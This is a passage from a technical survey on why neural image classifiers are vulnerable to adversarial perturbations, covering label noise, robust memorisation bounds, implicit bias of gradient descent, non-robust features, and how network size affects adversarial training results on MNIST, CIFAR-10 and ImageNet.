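Sanyal and colleagues give an example in which robustness depends on the choice of model family. The inputs are numbers close to integers, and the label depends on whether certain binary digits of the nearest integer have an odd or even sum. A family of classifiers that compute such sums cannot fit randomly flipped labels, but its best member learns the true rule and withstands any perturbation smaller than 1/4. A family built from intervals can fit the flipped labels by placing a tiny interval around each one. Its best members still classify new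 inputs correctly, but with enough training data, at least a tenth of those inputs are vulnerable to even a very small perturbation.

Consistent with the theory, Sanyal and colleagues found that networks trained to zero training error became more vulnerable to adversarial attack as label noise increased. They also inspected every training image that robustly trained networks got wrong, and found mislabelled images in both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Adversarial training and TRADES did not fit some of the mislabelled images. They also failed to fit some unusual but correctly labelled images, which partly explains why such training lowers accuracy on unaltered test images.

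Label noise is only part of the explanation. Sanyal and colleagues report that removing wrong labels does not make a network robust, and that networks are much more vulnerable than memorised noise alone would explain. They also attribute some of the vulnerability to a bias towards overly simple decision boundaries. Random label noise may also exaggerate the effect, since Paleka and Sanyal found that human labelling mistakes did less harm than random errors at the same rate.

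### Robust fitting at a fixed radius

The theory of robust memorisation concerns how large a network must be to fit every set of n sufficiently separated points robustly, whatever their labels. It assumes neither label noise nor any particular data distribution. Allowing every labelling has much the same effect as assuming noise, because no simple rule fits them all.

A family's VC dimension, one measure of its capacity, is the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. Fitting any n points requires a VC dimension of at least n, and a four-layer network with about n parameters can fit them with a VC dimension of at most order n log n. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) proved that robust fitting requires a VC dimension of order nd if the balls around the points may almost touch.

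The factor of d arises because a pair of points can be oriented in many ways. Suppose two training points with different labels lie 2ε apart, and d test positions are marked around their midpoint, one along each coordinate axis at a distance of ε/√d from it. If the balls around the two points have a radius slightly above ε√(1 − 1/d), the pair can be rotated about its midpoint to put each marked position in either ball, in any combination, so the family must be able to label the d positions in every possible way. With n/2 such pairs placed far apart, the same holds for all nd/2 positions.

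In 100 dimensions, this argument needs a radius of about 99.5 per cent of ε. Let ρ be the ratio of the radius to half the smallest distance between differently labelled points, so balls touch at ρ = 1. *The Cost of Robustness* extends the argument to smaller radii by using fewer axes, and obtains a VC dimension of order n/(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.5 this is only 1.33n, without the factor of d.

In general, the theorem of Gao and colleagues guarantees fewer parameters than Bubeck and Sellke suggest when they describe it as a restricted version of their law for functions with bounded L. The theorem requires a VC dimension of order nd, but a deep ReLU network with p parameters can have a VC dimension of order p². The theorem therefore guarantees only that p is at least of order √(nd). For n = 10,000 and d = 100, that is 1,000 parameters instead of 1,000,000. The theorem gives about nd parameters, up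 to logarithms, only for networks with a fixed number of layers.

*The Cost of Robustness* combines this approach with a bound on the width of the first layer and gives explicit constructions for comparison. The results for n = 10,000 and d = 100, without constants and logarithms, are as follows.

| Radius ratio ρ | Parameters that some data sets require | Parameters that suffice for every data set |
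|---|---|---|
| 0.000002 or less | 200 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 2,700 | 6.3 million |
| Close to 1 | 11,000 | 100 million |

The two columns agree at tiny radii, but at larger radii the number of weights needed is very uncertain. It also depends on whether weights that are zero are counted, as they are in these figures. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, count only nonzero weights and show that about nd of them, here 1,000,000, are enough for every ρ below 0.5. No one has proved that robust fitting at such radii requires that many.

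### Why narrow networks can suffice

The smooth two-layer networks described earlier have about one neuron per training point, but a deep network can fit its data robustly with far fewer neurons in each layer. Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, prove that a ReLU network of width k can fit any n points robustly if the radius is at most

0.076 × n^(−2/(k−6)) / √d

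times the smallest distance between differently labelled points, for widths from 7 to d + 5. With n = 10,000 and d = 100, width 7 guarantees a radius of less than a ten-billionth of that distance, and width 25 guarantees about 0.3 per cent of it. For widths below d, they also prove that the radius must shrink as n grows unless the width grows at least in proportion to log n.

These networks first project the inputs onto a few directions. A suitable projection onto m dimensions multiplies the distances between points by about √(m/d) but leaves the radius of the balls unchanged, so the balls stay apart only if ρ is below roughly √(m/d). When ρ is of order 1/√d, m proportional to log n is enough. The remaining layers process the training points one at a time, which makes the network narrow but extremely deep.

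Larger balls require a wider first layer. *The Cost of Robustness* demonstrates this with d points at distance 1 from the origin, one along each axis, all labelled differently from the origin. The output of a first layer of width m is unaffected by changes in at least d − m independent directions. At least one of the d points therefore lies within √(m/d) of an input that has the same first-layer output as the origin. If an input in that point's ball and an input in the origin's ball have the same first-layer output, the network must give them the same label. Avoiding this takes a width of at least ρ²d, which is 25 neurons for ρ = 0.5 and d = 100. According to Egosi and colleagues, a width of d + 6 is enough for every radius at which the balls do not touch.

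Their results are compatible with the law of robustness, which constrains the number of parameters, not the width. Their narrow networks still have many parameters because their depth is of order nk log k, or about a million layers for width 25 in the example. A robust fit also allows the function to be very steep between the balls. Even a flatter function would not violate the law. If differently labelled points are about 1 apart, a Lipschitz constant of order √d is enough to protect a radius of order 1/√d, and the law requires a constant of at least order √d for a model with about n parameters.

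### Robust accuracy on new data

Gao and colleagues also prove that adversarial training of a sufficiently wide network brings the loss on perturbed training points close to its minimum, at least for the attack used in training. In practice, the difficulty is making this robustness carry over to new inputs. Li and colleagues show that this can require a vastly larger network, even when a plane separates the two classes.

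Their example starts from a grid with K positions along each of d − 1 coordinates, all at height 1/2 in the last coordinate. They raise or lower each grid point by a tiny amount and label it by the direction of the shift. A plane at height 1/2 classifies every point correctly, and an efficient algorithm can learn such a plane from a number of examples proportional to d. But a perturbation larger than the shift can hide whether a point was raised or lowered. A robust classifier must therefore determine each point's label from its other coordinates, and the labels can follow any pattern.

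With K = 10 and d = 100, there are 10⁹⁹ grid points. Li and colleagues prove that when the classes are a distance s apart, there is some pattern of labels for which every ReLU network with fewer than about s^(−(d−1)/6) parameters has a robust test error above a fixed constant. For s = 0.1, this is about 3 × 10¹⁶ parameters, ignoring constants. Robustly fitting 10,000 training points from the same grid takes only about a million nonzero weights. More training data or a better algorithm would not help a network below the size required for low robust test error, because no choice of its weights gives a robust classifier.

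The example is a worst case, with labels that are effectively random at the scale of the perturbation. If the data lie on a suitably regular k-dimensional surface, a network whose size is exponential in roughly k, up to a factor of log d in the exponent, is enough. Li and colleagues prove that exponential growth in k is also unavoidable for some classes on such surfaces, with a lower bound of order

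(s√(d/k))^(−k/2),

where s is now the distance between the classes in the maximum norm.

For CIFAR-10, the closest differently labelled training images are 0.21 apart, and k is about 26 by the highest of Pope and colleagues' estimates. With these values, s√(d/k) is about 2.3, so the formula gives a number below 1, which places no restriction on size. Li and colleagues conjecture that limited expressive power is the fundamental reason for low robust test accuracy. Their theorems show that this is possible but don't establish it for photographs.

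### The law and the robust generalisation gap

More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the law to the robust generalisation gap, the difference between the expected squared error under attack on new data and the same error on the training set. Suppose a function with Lipschitz constant L has an ordinary training error of at most σ² − ε. A perturbation of length r changes its output by at most Lr, so its training error under attack is at most (√(σ² − ε) + Lr)². Its expected error on new data is at least σ², with or without an attack. The gap is therefore at least

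σ² − (√(σ² − ε) + Lr)².

When a model exactly fits labels of which 5 per cent are wrong, with L = 2 and r = 0.1, its training error under attack is at most 0.04 and its expected error is at least 0.19, so the gap is at least 0.15. This lower bound on the gap is positive whenever Lr is below σ − √(σ² − ε), which is about 0.44 here.

This proves that fitting noise smoothly creates a robust generalisation gap, but the attack does not contribute to the bound. The guaranteed gap is 0.19 without any perturbation and shrinks as r grows. It comes entirely from noise in the test labels, so a gap of this size does not imply that an attacker can change the model's answers.

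More and colleagues then turn the gap into a lower bound on L. The worst squared error within a ball depends only on the function's highest and lowest values there, both of which are Lipschitz functions of the ball's centre with the same constant L. These worst-case errors can therefore match random signs at most eight times as well as the original functions can. For arbitrary bounded data, the resulting lower bound is of order n^(1/d), the same order that Wu and colleagues found without considering attacks.

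Their other result covers only functions whose squared loss under attack has a mean square of at most q on new data. Up to constants that depend on d, they obtain

L ≥ Δ / (r√(σ² − ε) + Dn^(−1/d) + r√Δ), with Δ = ε − n^(−1/d) − √(q/n),

where D is the diameter of the input region and Δ must be positive. More and colleagues conclude that the order of the Lipschitz bound changes with the perturbation radius r at this local scale.

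That conclusion comes more from the method of proof than from the functions themselves. Any function that meets the conditions for some radius r also meets them for r = 0, because removing the attack can only lower the loss. The formula with r = 0 therefore applies to the same functions and gives a higher bound, again of order n^(1/d). The bound is also uninformative for realistic amounts of high-dimensional data. With d = 100 and ε = 0.19, ignoring constants, Δ is positive only if n exceeds about 10⁷².

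These bounds do not include the number of parameters. More and colleagues note that adding it would require a further assumption about the data, such as isoperimetry. They also leave the extension to cross-entropy and any experimental test to future work. It remains open whether a model with enough parameters for a smooth fit will also have a low robust test error.

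## Whether training finds the smooth solutions that size allows

The law of robustness makes size necessary for a smooth fit, but whether a large network reaches one depends on training. Shmalo's two-layer networks, for instance, hardly became flatter with width. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) studies two models simple enough that a formula gives the outcome of gradient descent. One model stays fragile at every size with common activation functions, while the other, with a symmetric activation function, becomes robust at about the size the law requires.

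### Two models with a known training outcome

Bombari and colleagues measure the sensitivity of a trained function f at a new input z:

sensitivity = ‖z‖ × ‖∇f(z)‖.

An attacker who changes the input by 1 per cent of its length changes the output by at most about 0.01 times the sensitivity, as long as f is roughly linear over that distance. Outputs have a size of about 1, so a model is robust in this sense if its sensitivity stays bounded as n and d grow. For inputs of length 1, the sensitivity is the length of the gradient at z.

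The Lipschitz constant L is a maximum over all inputs, whereas the sensitivity describes a typical input. High sensitivity therefore implies a large L, but L can also be large when sensitivity is low. Low sensitivity doesn't imply useful predictions either, since the network with one cap per training point has zero sensitivity and zero output at almost every new input.

The fragile model, called random features, is a two-layer network whose input weights are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the m output weights, so p = m. If they start at zero and m is large enough, gradient descent on the squared error converges to the exact fit with the smallest output weights. Bombari and colleagues prove that the sensitivity of this fit is at least of order n^(1/6), however large m is. The theorem requires noisy labels, isoperimetric inputs, m well above both n and d, and n somewhat below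 d^(3/2).

Extra neurons don't help because their number, m, cancels out. The gradient at z is a weighted sum of the training labels. Since the noise in the labels is independent of the inputs, it cannot cancel systematically in this sum, so the sizes of the weights and the noise set an approximate lower bound on the gradient's length. Each weight combines how well the neurons' slopes at z line up with their responses to the training inputs, which grows in proportion to m, with a factor from solving for the output weights, which shrinks in proportion to 1/m. When n exceeds d, the resulting bound is of order d/√n times the standard deviation of the noise. For n = 10,000 and d = 1,000, d/√n is 10, whether the network has a hundred thousand neurons or the ten million that the law requires.

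The other model is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. It describes a wide two-layer network whose input weights move only slightly during training, a regime known as lazy training. The output weights are fixed at +1 and −1. For small changes Δ_i in the input weights w_i, the change in the output is approximately

f(x) = ±(Δ₁·x)ψ′(w₁·x) ± … ± (Δ_m·x)ψ′(w_m·x),

where ψ′ is the slope of the activation function ψ at the starting weights. Training adjusts the Δ_i, which makes d parameters per neuron and p = md in total. If ψ is even, meaning that ψ(−u) = ψ(u), and m is at least of order n, the sensitivity is at most of order √(nd/p), up to a logarithm. It is therefore bounded once p exceeds nd by a logarithmic factor.

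Bombari and colleagues present this as a proof, for their measure, of the conjecture that two-layer networks can reach √(n/m). But for the narrower networks that the conjecture also covers, their bound is of order n/m, up to a logarithm, much like the bound Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj get from an explicit construction. The theorem also assumes that m is at most of order d, so the robust case needs fewer training points than input dimensions, a condition CIFAR-10 does not meet.

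The contrast between the two models depends at least as much on the activation function as on which layer is trained. The negative theorem requires ψ to have a nonzero average slope over Gaussian inputs. This holds for tanh, which rises everywhere, but not for u², whose positive and negative slopes cancel. In experiments with 1,000-dimensional Gaussian data, the sensitivity of random features levelled off with tanh but kept falling with u². The NTK model behaved the same way, and with tanh its sensitivity levelled off at about ten times the value for u². The differences also appeared on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

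An even ψ can make the NTK model generalize poorly in a way that the sensitivity does not measure. The model gives the same output at x and −x, so on centred data whose label is the sign of the first coordinate, it could fit the training set and still do no better than guessing on new inputs.

### Networks with random weights

In the NTK model, the neurons start in pairs with equal input weights and opposite output weights, so the initial output is zero. Bombari and colleagues cite earlier findings that robustness after lazy training requires such a start. Otherwise the network's initial random function remains part of the trained function, and random networks are not robust.

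Even a random linear function can change sign when its input moves by a small fraction of its length. Let w be a random direction of length 1 and x an input of length √d. The output w·x is typically about 1 in size, so moving x by a distance of about 1 along w can change the output's sign. That distance is about 1/√d of the input's length. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, so the perturbation is about 1.8 per cent of the input's length.

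*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved that random ReLU networks have the same weakness, up to logarithms, if each layer is much narrower than the one before. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) removed this restriction for two-layer networks. For ReLU, its theorem shows that a single step along the gradient changes the network's answer at widths from about d log² d up to nearly exponential in d.

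In the proof for smooth activation functions, the input has length √d, the output and the length of the gradient are both of order 1, and the second derivative in any direction is at most of order 1/√d. Over a distance of 1, the gradient therefore changes by at most about 1/√d, so the function is nearly linear over the distance the attacker needs. This supports Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that excessive linearity causes adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the two-layer result to a broader class of activation functions.

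Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, did the same for any fixed number of layers. Their result applies only in the limit of very large networks, because even with one hidden layer the proof requires the width of the narrowest layer to exceed the 240th power of the logarithm of the width of the widest. They also show that the fragility disappears at extreme depth. If the number of layers grows like a power of d, a random network can be almost constant, so no small perturbation changes its answer, but it also cannot tell inputs apart.

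None of these theorems covers trained networks. In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to separate odd from even MNIST digits. They scaled the images to length 28, and for most of 1,000 images they found an adversarial example only a few units away. That distance agrees with the theory, but the trained networks may have been fragile for a different reason. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the near-linear behaviour.

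### Width, depth and the starting weights

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, examine how the choice of starting weights interacts with width and depth. They measure the average change in output, to first order, under a random perturbation of length up to ε. For a network with one output, this is the average gradient length multiplied by about 0.8ε/√d. The measure understates the change an attacker can cause by a factor of about √d, but at a fixed d it ranks networks by their average gradient length.

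For lazy training, Zhu and colleagues derive an upper bound that first rises with width and then falls towards a constant. In a network with D layers, the part that depends on the width m is proportional to

√m × e^(−m/D³),

which peaks at m = D³/2, or 500 neurons for ten layers. Two earlier analyses had concluded that wider networks are less robust, because their upper bounds grew like √m. The tighter bound removes that reason for concern, but since it levels off, it gives no reason to expect ever-increasing robustness either. In networks trained on MNIST, with widths from 16 to 16,384, the measured quantity also rose and then fell.

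The effect of depth depends on the variance of the starting weights. He initialisation uses a variance of 2/m, which compensates for the half of the signal that ReLU removes at each layer, and the bound gets worse with depth. LeCun initialisation uses 1/m, and the bound is multiplied by an additional factor of (1/√2)^(D−2), which is 1/16 for ten layers. MNIST networks showed both trends after training.

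At the start of training, however, the advantage of LeCun initialization comes only from scale, because the smaller weights shrink these networks' outputs and gradients by the same factor. A similar doubt applies to their theorem for non-lazy training, in which two-layer networks start from very small weights that then change a great deal. The bound improves with width at every starting scale the theorem allows, but it covers only the early stage of training, when the outputs may still be close to zero.

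### Why gradient descent can prefer a fragile network

Many networks fit the same data, and gradient descent favours some of them even when nothing in the loss asks for it. This tendency is called implicit bias. For two-layer ReLU networks trained with cross-entropy on two classes, Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, had described it mathematically. Once the training loss is small enough, the weights keep growing, but their proportions settle. They approach a solution of the first-order conditions for the problem

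minimise the sum of all squared parameters, subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training point.

For a linear classifier, the smallest weights that achieve these scores also give the largest distance between the training points and the decision boundary. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) showed in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that for networks, minimizing the weights can conflict with maximizing this distance.

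Their simplest example has d training points, one on each coordinate axis at distance √d from the origin, half labelled +1 and half −1. One network gives each point x_j its own neuron,

y_j ReLU(2x_j·x/d − 1).

In one network, each training point has its own neuron, which outputs the label y_j at that point and has a threshold that keeps it inactive at all the others. Changing this network's answer takes a perturbation of length at least √d/2. Another network uses neurons of the form y_j ReLU(x_j·x/d). It fits the labels equally well and has smaller weights and no thresholds, so the minimisation problem favours it. But each training point lies exactly on the boundary where every other neuron switches on, so an attacker can move a positive point slightly towards all the negative ones at once. The d/2 negative neurons then contribute −4/d each, or −2 in total, which changes the output from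 +1 to −1. This perturbation has length 2√2, about 2.8, for every d.

With d = 10,000, the first network withstands perturbations of length 50, while the second fails at 2.8. When the inputs are rescaled to length 1, the first network's Lipschitz constant is at most about 3.5 within the ball of possible inputs, and the second's is at least 70. Both networks have about d² parameters for d points, which is the nd that the law requires, so a smooth fit is possible at this size. However, the preference for small weights suggests that training would find the steep one.

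The general theorem covers training points that are nearly at right angles to one another. If each class has a fixed share of the n points, every network that satisfies the first-order conditions has adversarial perturbations of order √(d/n) at every training point, regardless of its number of neurons. In the accompanying experiments, Vardi and colleagues trained networks with widths from 100 to 8,000 on random points with coin-flip labels, and the perturbation needed to change the predicted labels hardly varied with width. They trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, far beyond ordinary practice, to approach the limit that the theorem describes.

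### Clusters and averaged directions

Vulnerability at the training points matters less than vulnerability at new inputs. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces the points with k Gaussian clusters, whose centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal. All inputs in a cluster have the same label. With somewhat more than k training examples, every network that satisfies the first-order conditions classifies almost all new inputs correctly, but a perturbation of order √(d/k) changes its classification of almost all of them. A network with one neuron per cluster would withstand perturbations of order √d, and so would a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest training point, at least when the clusters are tight.

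The mechanism is easiest to follow in the version in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024), where the centres have length 1 and are exactly at right angles. Suppose half the clusters are positive. A network can classify the data with two neurons. One adds the input's coordinates along the positive centres, the other does the same for the negative centres, and the output is the first sum minus the second. At a positive centre, the first sum is 1 and the second is 0.

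An attacker can lower each positive coordinate by 1/k and raise each negative one by 1/k. The first sum then falls to 1/2, the second rises to 1/2, and the output is zero. The perturbation consists of k steps of size 1/k at right angles to one another, so its length is 1/√k. For 100 clusters that is 0.1, but the centres are 1.41 apart, so a classifier could in principle withstand perturbations of up to 0.71. The network is fragile because it responds to all k directions at every input, although only one is relevant to any given input.

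Frei and colleagues point out that the same perturbation, apart from its sign, works for nearly every input and for every network that training might produce. Attacks on real networks often have both properties.

This example has no label noise, so the law of robustness sets no lower bound on L. A network with k neurons would be large enough to fit the data smoothly, but training still produces a steep function. Too few parameters and fitted noise therefore cannot be the only causes of steepness.

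Min and Vidal propose changing the activation function. If each neuron responds to a single centre and the network cubes each neuron's output, then under the attack above the correct neuron still contributes 0.99³ and the negative ones subtract only 50 × 0.01³, so the score stays at about 0.97. They prove that this classifier withstands perturbations nearly as long as any classifier could. They conjecture that training finds it, and support this with a partial analysis and experiments. Shallow networks with the new activation function were also much more robust than ordinary ReLU networks on real data sets.

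Giving every cluster its own neuron is not enough to make a network robust. The fragile network of Vardi and colleagues also has one neuron per point, but the small contributions from its neurons add up. A threshold or a power has to suppress them.

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proved the corresponding claim for ordinary ReLU networks. If the cluster centres are exactly perpendicular, the starting weights are small and the output weights are fixed, gradient descent makes each neuron's weights approach an average of cluster centres. This result holds after a finite number of steps, whereas the earlier theorems describe the limit of infinitely long training.

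Li and colleagues propose training with more detailed labels. If the network is trained to identify the cluster and not just the class, it learns separate directions, and merging its answers afterwards gives a two-class classifier with the best possible robustness. By this reasoning, a network that has to tell odd digits from even ones should first learn all ten digits. Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 supported the idea. Li and colleagues also cite work in which annotating the parts of objects made recognition systems considerably more robust. The method depends on someone knowing which finer categories matter.

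It is uncertain how far the theorems extend to practical networks, because they concern two-layer networks and data with a special geometry, in which the number of nearly perpendicular clusters cannot exceed roughly d. There is also contrary evidence. Von Berg and colleagues cite 2025 work in which gradient descent favoured classifiers with few connected decision regions, which they regard as a sign of larger distances to the boundary. In their own experiments, those distances generally grew with width before levelling off, but Vardi and colleagues found that width had almost no effect in experiments with random labels.

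### Predictive features that are easy to reverse

Another explanation is that the vulnerability comes from the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that images contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. They called these patterns non-robust features. Training only for accuracy encourages a network to use them, even if people cannot see them.

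Their key experiment altered each training image slightly so that a trained network assigned it to a different class, and then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new data set looked mislabelled, with pictures of dogs marked "cat". Yet a new network trained on it classified unaltered test images far better than chance. It could not have learned to do so from accidental quirks of the first network alone, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also predict the correct class in real photographs.

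Preetum Nakkiran replied the same year, in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, by constructing adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks. A new network trained on them could not learn to classify ordinary images. Both kinds of adversarial example can therefore exist, and the original experiment does not show that every one relies on a predictive pattern.

The feature account is largely compatible with the Lipschitz account. A score that depends on an easily reversed pattern is steep relative to its margin, and the feature account suggests why training makes it steep. In the clustered data, the sum of all the centres, each multiplied by its label, is a non-robust feature. Frei and colleagues show that this sum predicts almost every label, but that a perturbation of order √(d/k) reverses the prediction. The individual centres are robust features. Li and colleagues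 conjecture that networks trained on real images also merge many local, meaningful features into one that is predictive but fragile.

The two accounts imply different remedies for the fragility. If a model is fragile because it has fitted label noise with too few parameters, cleaner labels or a larger model should allow a flatter function. If it is fragile because it relies on a predictive pattern that an attacker can reverse, both changes leave that pattern in the data, and a network trained for ordinary accuracy can still benefit from using it. Training would then have to make such patterns unhelpful, for example by including images in which an attacker has already reversed them.

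## Model size and robustness in trained image classifiers

Adversarial training makes easily reversed patterns much less useful to the network. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave the method its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For each training image, they considered the largest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause, and they looked for weights that minimise the average of these losses. Computing the largest loss exactly is infeasible for networks of ordinary size, so they approximated it by projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack starts at a random point within the allowed range and takes small steps that increase the loss, moving any pixel that leaves the range back to the edge after each step. The same paper reports how robustness changes with network size, and Bubeck and Sellke later compared those results with the law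 of robustness.

### Network size on MNIST

Madry and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest network had 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and 64 neurons in a fully connected layer. They repeatedly doubled all three numbers. Pooling shrinks the 28 by 28 image to 7 by 7 before the fully connected layer, which contains most of the weights. In the smallest network, that layer has about 12,500 weights (49 × 4 × 64). Two doublings raise this to about 200,000, and four raise it to 3.2 million.

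Small networks could learn to classify unaltered digits, but under adversarial training they gave every image the same label, which is right about 10 per cent of the time. Bubeck and Sellke read from the published curve that accuracy under attack jumps from about 10 to about 90 per cent at around 200,000 parameters and reaches about 95 per cent at 3 million.

Bubeck and Sellke compared this range with nd, the size the law requires for a smooth fit. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so an effective dimension between 15 and 150 gives an nd of 0.9 to 9 million. They call the comparison highly speculative, but consider it much more accurate than the classical rule of one parameter per equation, which they estimate would give on the order of 10,000 parameters.

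The advantage over the classical rule depends on how one counts equations. A network with ten class scores has to match ten numbers per image, or 600,000 in all, which is inside the observed range. MNIST has ten classes and an estimated dimension of 7 to 13, so 10n and nd are nearly equal, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them. The observed range is also imprecise, because each doubling quadruples the number of weights in the fully connected layer, which makes the position of the jump uncertain by about a factor of four. The upper end of the range is the size of the largest network.

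Bubeck and Sellke also note that the law relates training error to the Euclidean Lipschitz constant, while the experiment measured accuracy on test images under a maximum-norm attack. They believe a version of the law holds for the maximum norm, and they assume that good robust accuracy implies a low training error and a small Lipschitz constant. The measured accuracy also depends on the attack. For the largest network, it was 95.6 per cent under a single gradient step but 89.3 per cent under 100-step PGD with 20 random starts. This difference is larger than the gain Bubeck and Sellke read from the curve between 200,000 and 3 million parameters.

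The noise level is a more serious difficulty. If it is a couple of per cent for MNIST, as Bubeck and Sellke suggest, the law restricts only networks that fit the last couple of per cent of the labels. The law allows a small network to leave those labels unfitted and still classify about 98 per cent of the digits smoothly. It therefore cannot explain why accuracy falls from 90 to 10 per cent.

Madry and colleagues' explanation for why robustness may require a larger network does not involve noise. A robust classifier has to assign the same label throughout a small cube around each image, so its decision boundary may need a more complicated shape than one that only has to separate the images themselves. A small network may be unable to represent such a boundary, or training may fail to find it.

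The robust MNIST network was also simpler than its size suggests. After adversarial training, only three of the 32 filters in its first layer were in use, each with a single nonzero weight. These filters compute ReLU(αx − β) for a pixel value x, which is flat at zero for dark pixels and slopes only at higher values. Slightly brightening a dark pixel therefore doesn't change a filter's output. This suits MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Robust accuracy depends on how flat the network is near real images, whereas the law concerns its steepest slope anywhere.

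*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) uses this finding to dispute the claim that capacity improves robustness, since the networks leave most of their capacity unused. It also calls surplus capacity a liability. The unused filters are weak evidence for that conclusion, because convolutional layers contain only a small share of this network's weights. A network may also need spare capacity during training to find a simple solution. When Madry and colleagues built the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD could fool it on every test image.

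### The ImageNet estimate

Bubeck and Sellke applied the same reasoning to ImageNet and suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because networks were still too small. They assumed 14 million images with about 200,000 numbers each, and an effective dimension about 100 times lower, or roughly 2,000. Multiplying the number of images by the effective dimension gives about 28 billion, and they estimated that a robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks trained for robustness on ImageNet by 2021 had between 100 million and 1 billion.

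Both inputs to this calculation are open to question. It takes ImageNet's dimension to be 2,000, but the only published estimate that Bubeck and Sellke cite, by Pope and colleagues, is about 40. It also counts all 14 million images in the full ImageNet collection, but classifiers usually train on only 1.2 million of them.

| Training images | Effective dimension | nd |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 2,000 | 28 billion |
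| 14 million | 40 | 560 million |
| 1.2 million | 2,000 | 2.4 billion |
| 1.2 million | 40 | 48 million |

With a dimension of 40, some or all of the robust networks of 2021 already had more than nd parameters. Any remaining fragility was therefore not due to a lack of parameters, at least according to the formula without its constants and logarithms.

The higher figure for the dimension is possible. Small clusters have a higher effective dimension, so 40 dimensions would act like 2,000 if the clusters had a radius of about 0.14. No one has measured ImageNet's clusters in a way that would settle this. The estimates in the table differ by a factor of almost 600, so we can't tell from them whether robust ImageNet classification needs larger models.

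### Width and accuracy on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10, with the usual limit of 8/255 on changes to each colour value, has been the main test case for adversarial training. Madry and colleagues made a residual network ten times as wide, giving it roughly a hundred times as many parameters, because the number of weights in a layer grows with the product of its inputs and outputs. After adversarial training, the wider network classified 87.3 per cent of unaltered test images correctly, up from 79.4 per cent. Under a 20-step PGD attack, accuracy rose only from 43.7 to 45.8 per cent. With ordinary training, the wider network still classified only 3.5 per cent of images correctly under the same attack, up from 0.8 per cent.

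Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, found out why width helps robustness less than expected. An image counts towards robust accuracy if the network classifies it correctly and the attack cannot change the answer. They measured these two conditions separately on 34-layer networks trained with TRADES, where λ sets the strength of the penalty on output changes.

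With λ = 6, the usual setting, a network of width 10 classified more unaltered images correctly than one of width 1, but the share of answers that the attack left unchanged fell from 69.3 to 67.3 per cent. Robust accuracy rose from 47.8 per cent at width 1 to 54.5 at width 5, but did not improve further at width 10, where it was 54.2. Researchers had usually tuned λ on small networks and kept the same value for large ones. When λ was tuned separately for each width, the widest network became the most robust.

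| Width | Parameters (rough count) | Best λ | Correct without attack | Answer unchanged by attack | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 million | 9 | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% |
| 5 | 12 million | 12 | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 46 million | 18 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% |

At these settings, the share of unchanged answers is nearly the same for all three networks, so the wider ones are more robust because they are right more often. This resembles the trade-off in the law, where a larger model can fit better at a given level of smoothness. The big improvement also occurs between 0.5 and 12 million parameters, a range that includes the 1.3 million that nd gives for 50,000 images and an effective dimension of 26. But accuracy without an attack improved by about as much over the same range. The law does not explain that improvement, because it concerns fitting noise in the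 training labels, not accuracy on new images.

Wu, Chen and colleagues also measured steepness during training. They recorded the largest gradient of the loss found in ten attack steps around each image, and it was generally larger in wider networks. Their theoretical explanation is that, in lazy training, this gradient is at most of order √m for a network of width m. An upper bound does not prove that wider networks are steeper, and Zhu and colleagues later derived a bound that levels off as width grows. The measurements are better evidence, but they describe the slope of the loss, which depends on the network's confidence as well as the network's steepness.

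### Size compared with data and training method

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained more than 150 networks on CIFAR-10, varying one factor at a time. Their smallest network, with 36 million parameters, had a robust accuracy of 50.8 per cent. In their comparison of depths and widths, the best network had about seven times as many parameters and reached 53.2 per cent.

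Adding 500,000 images from a larger collection of photographs, labelled by an ordinary classifier, raised robust accuracy to 58.4 per cent for the small network and 61.1 per cent for the large one. The extra data added about 7.7 points at either size, while the larger network added about 2.5 points with or without the data.

This result is hard to explain if the law's bound was the main limit on robustness. The bound on the Lipschitz constant is proportional to √n, so going from 50,000 to 550,000 images raises it by a factor of 3.3 for a network that continues to fit the noise. Under that assumption, more data should have made the networks less robust, or at least made size more valuable. Accuracy also does not jump near 154 million parameters, which is nd for CIFAR-10 if d is the number of inputs. Without extra data, it was between 51.8 and 52.7 per cent just below that size and 52.9 per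 cent at 186 million parameters.

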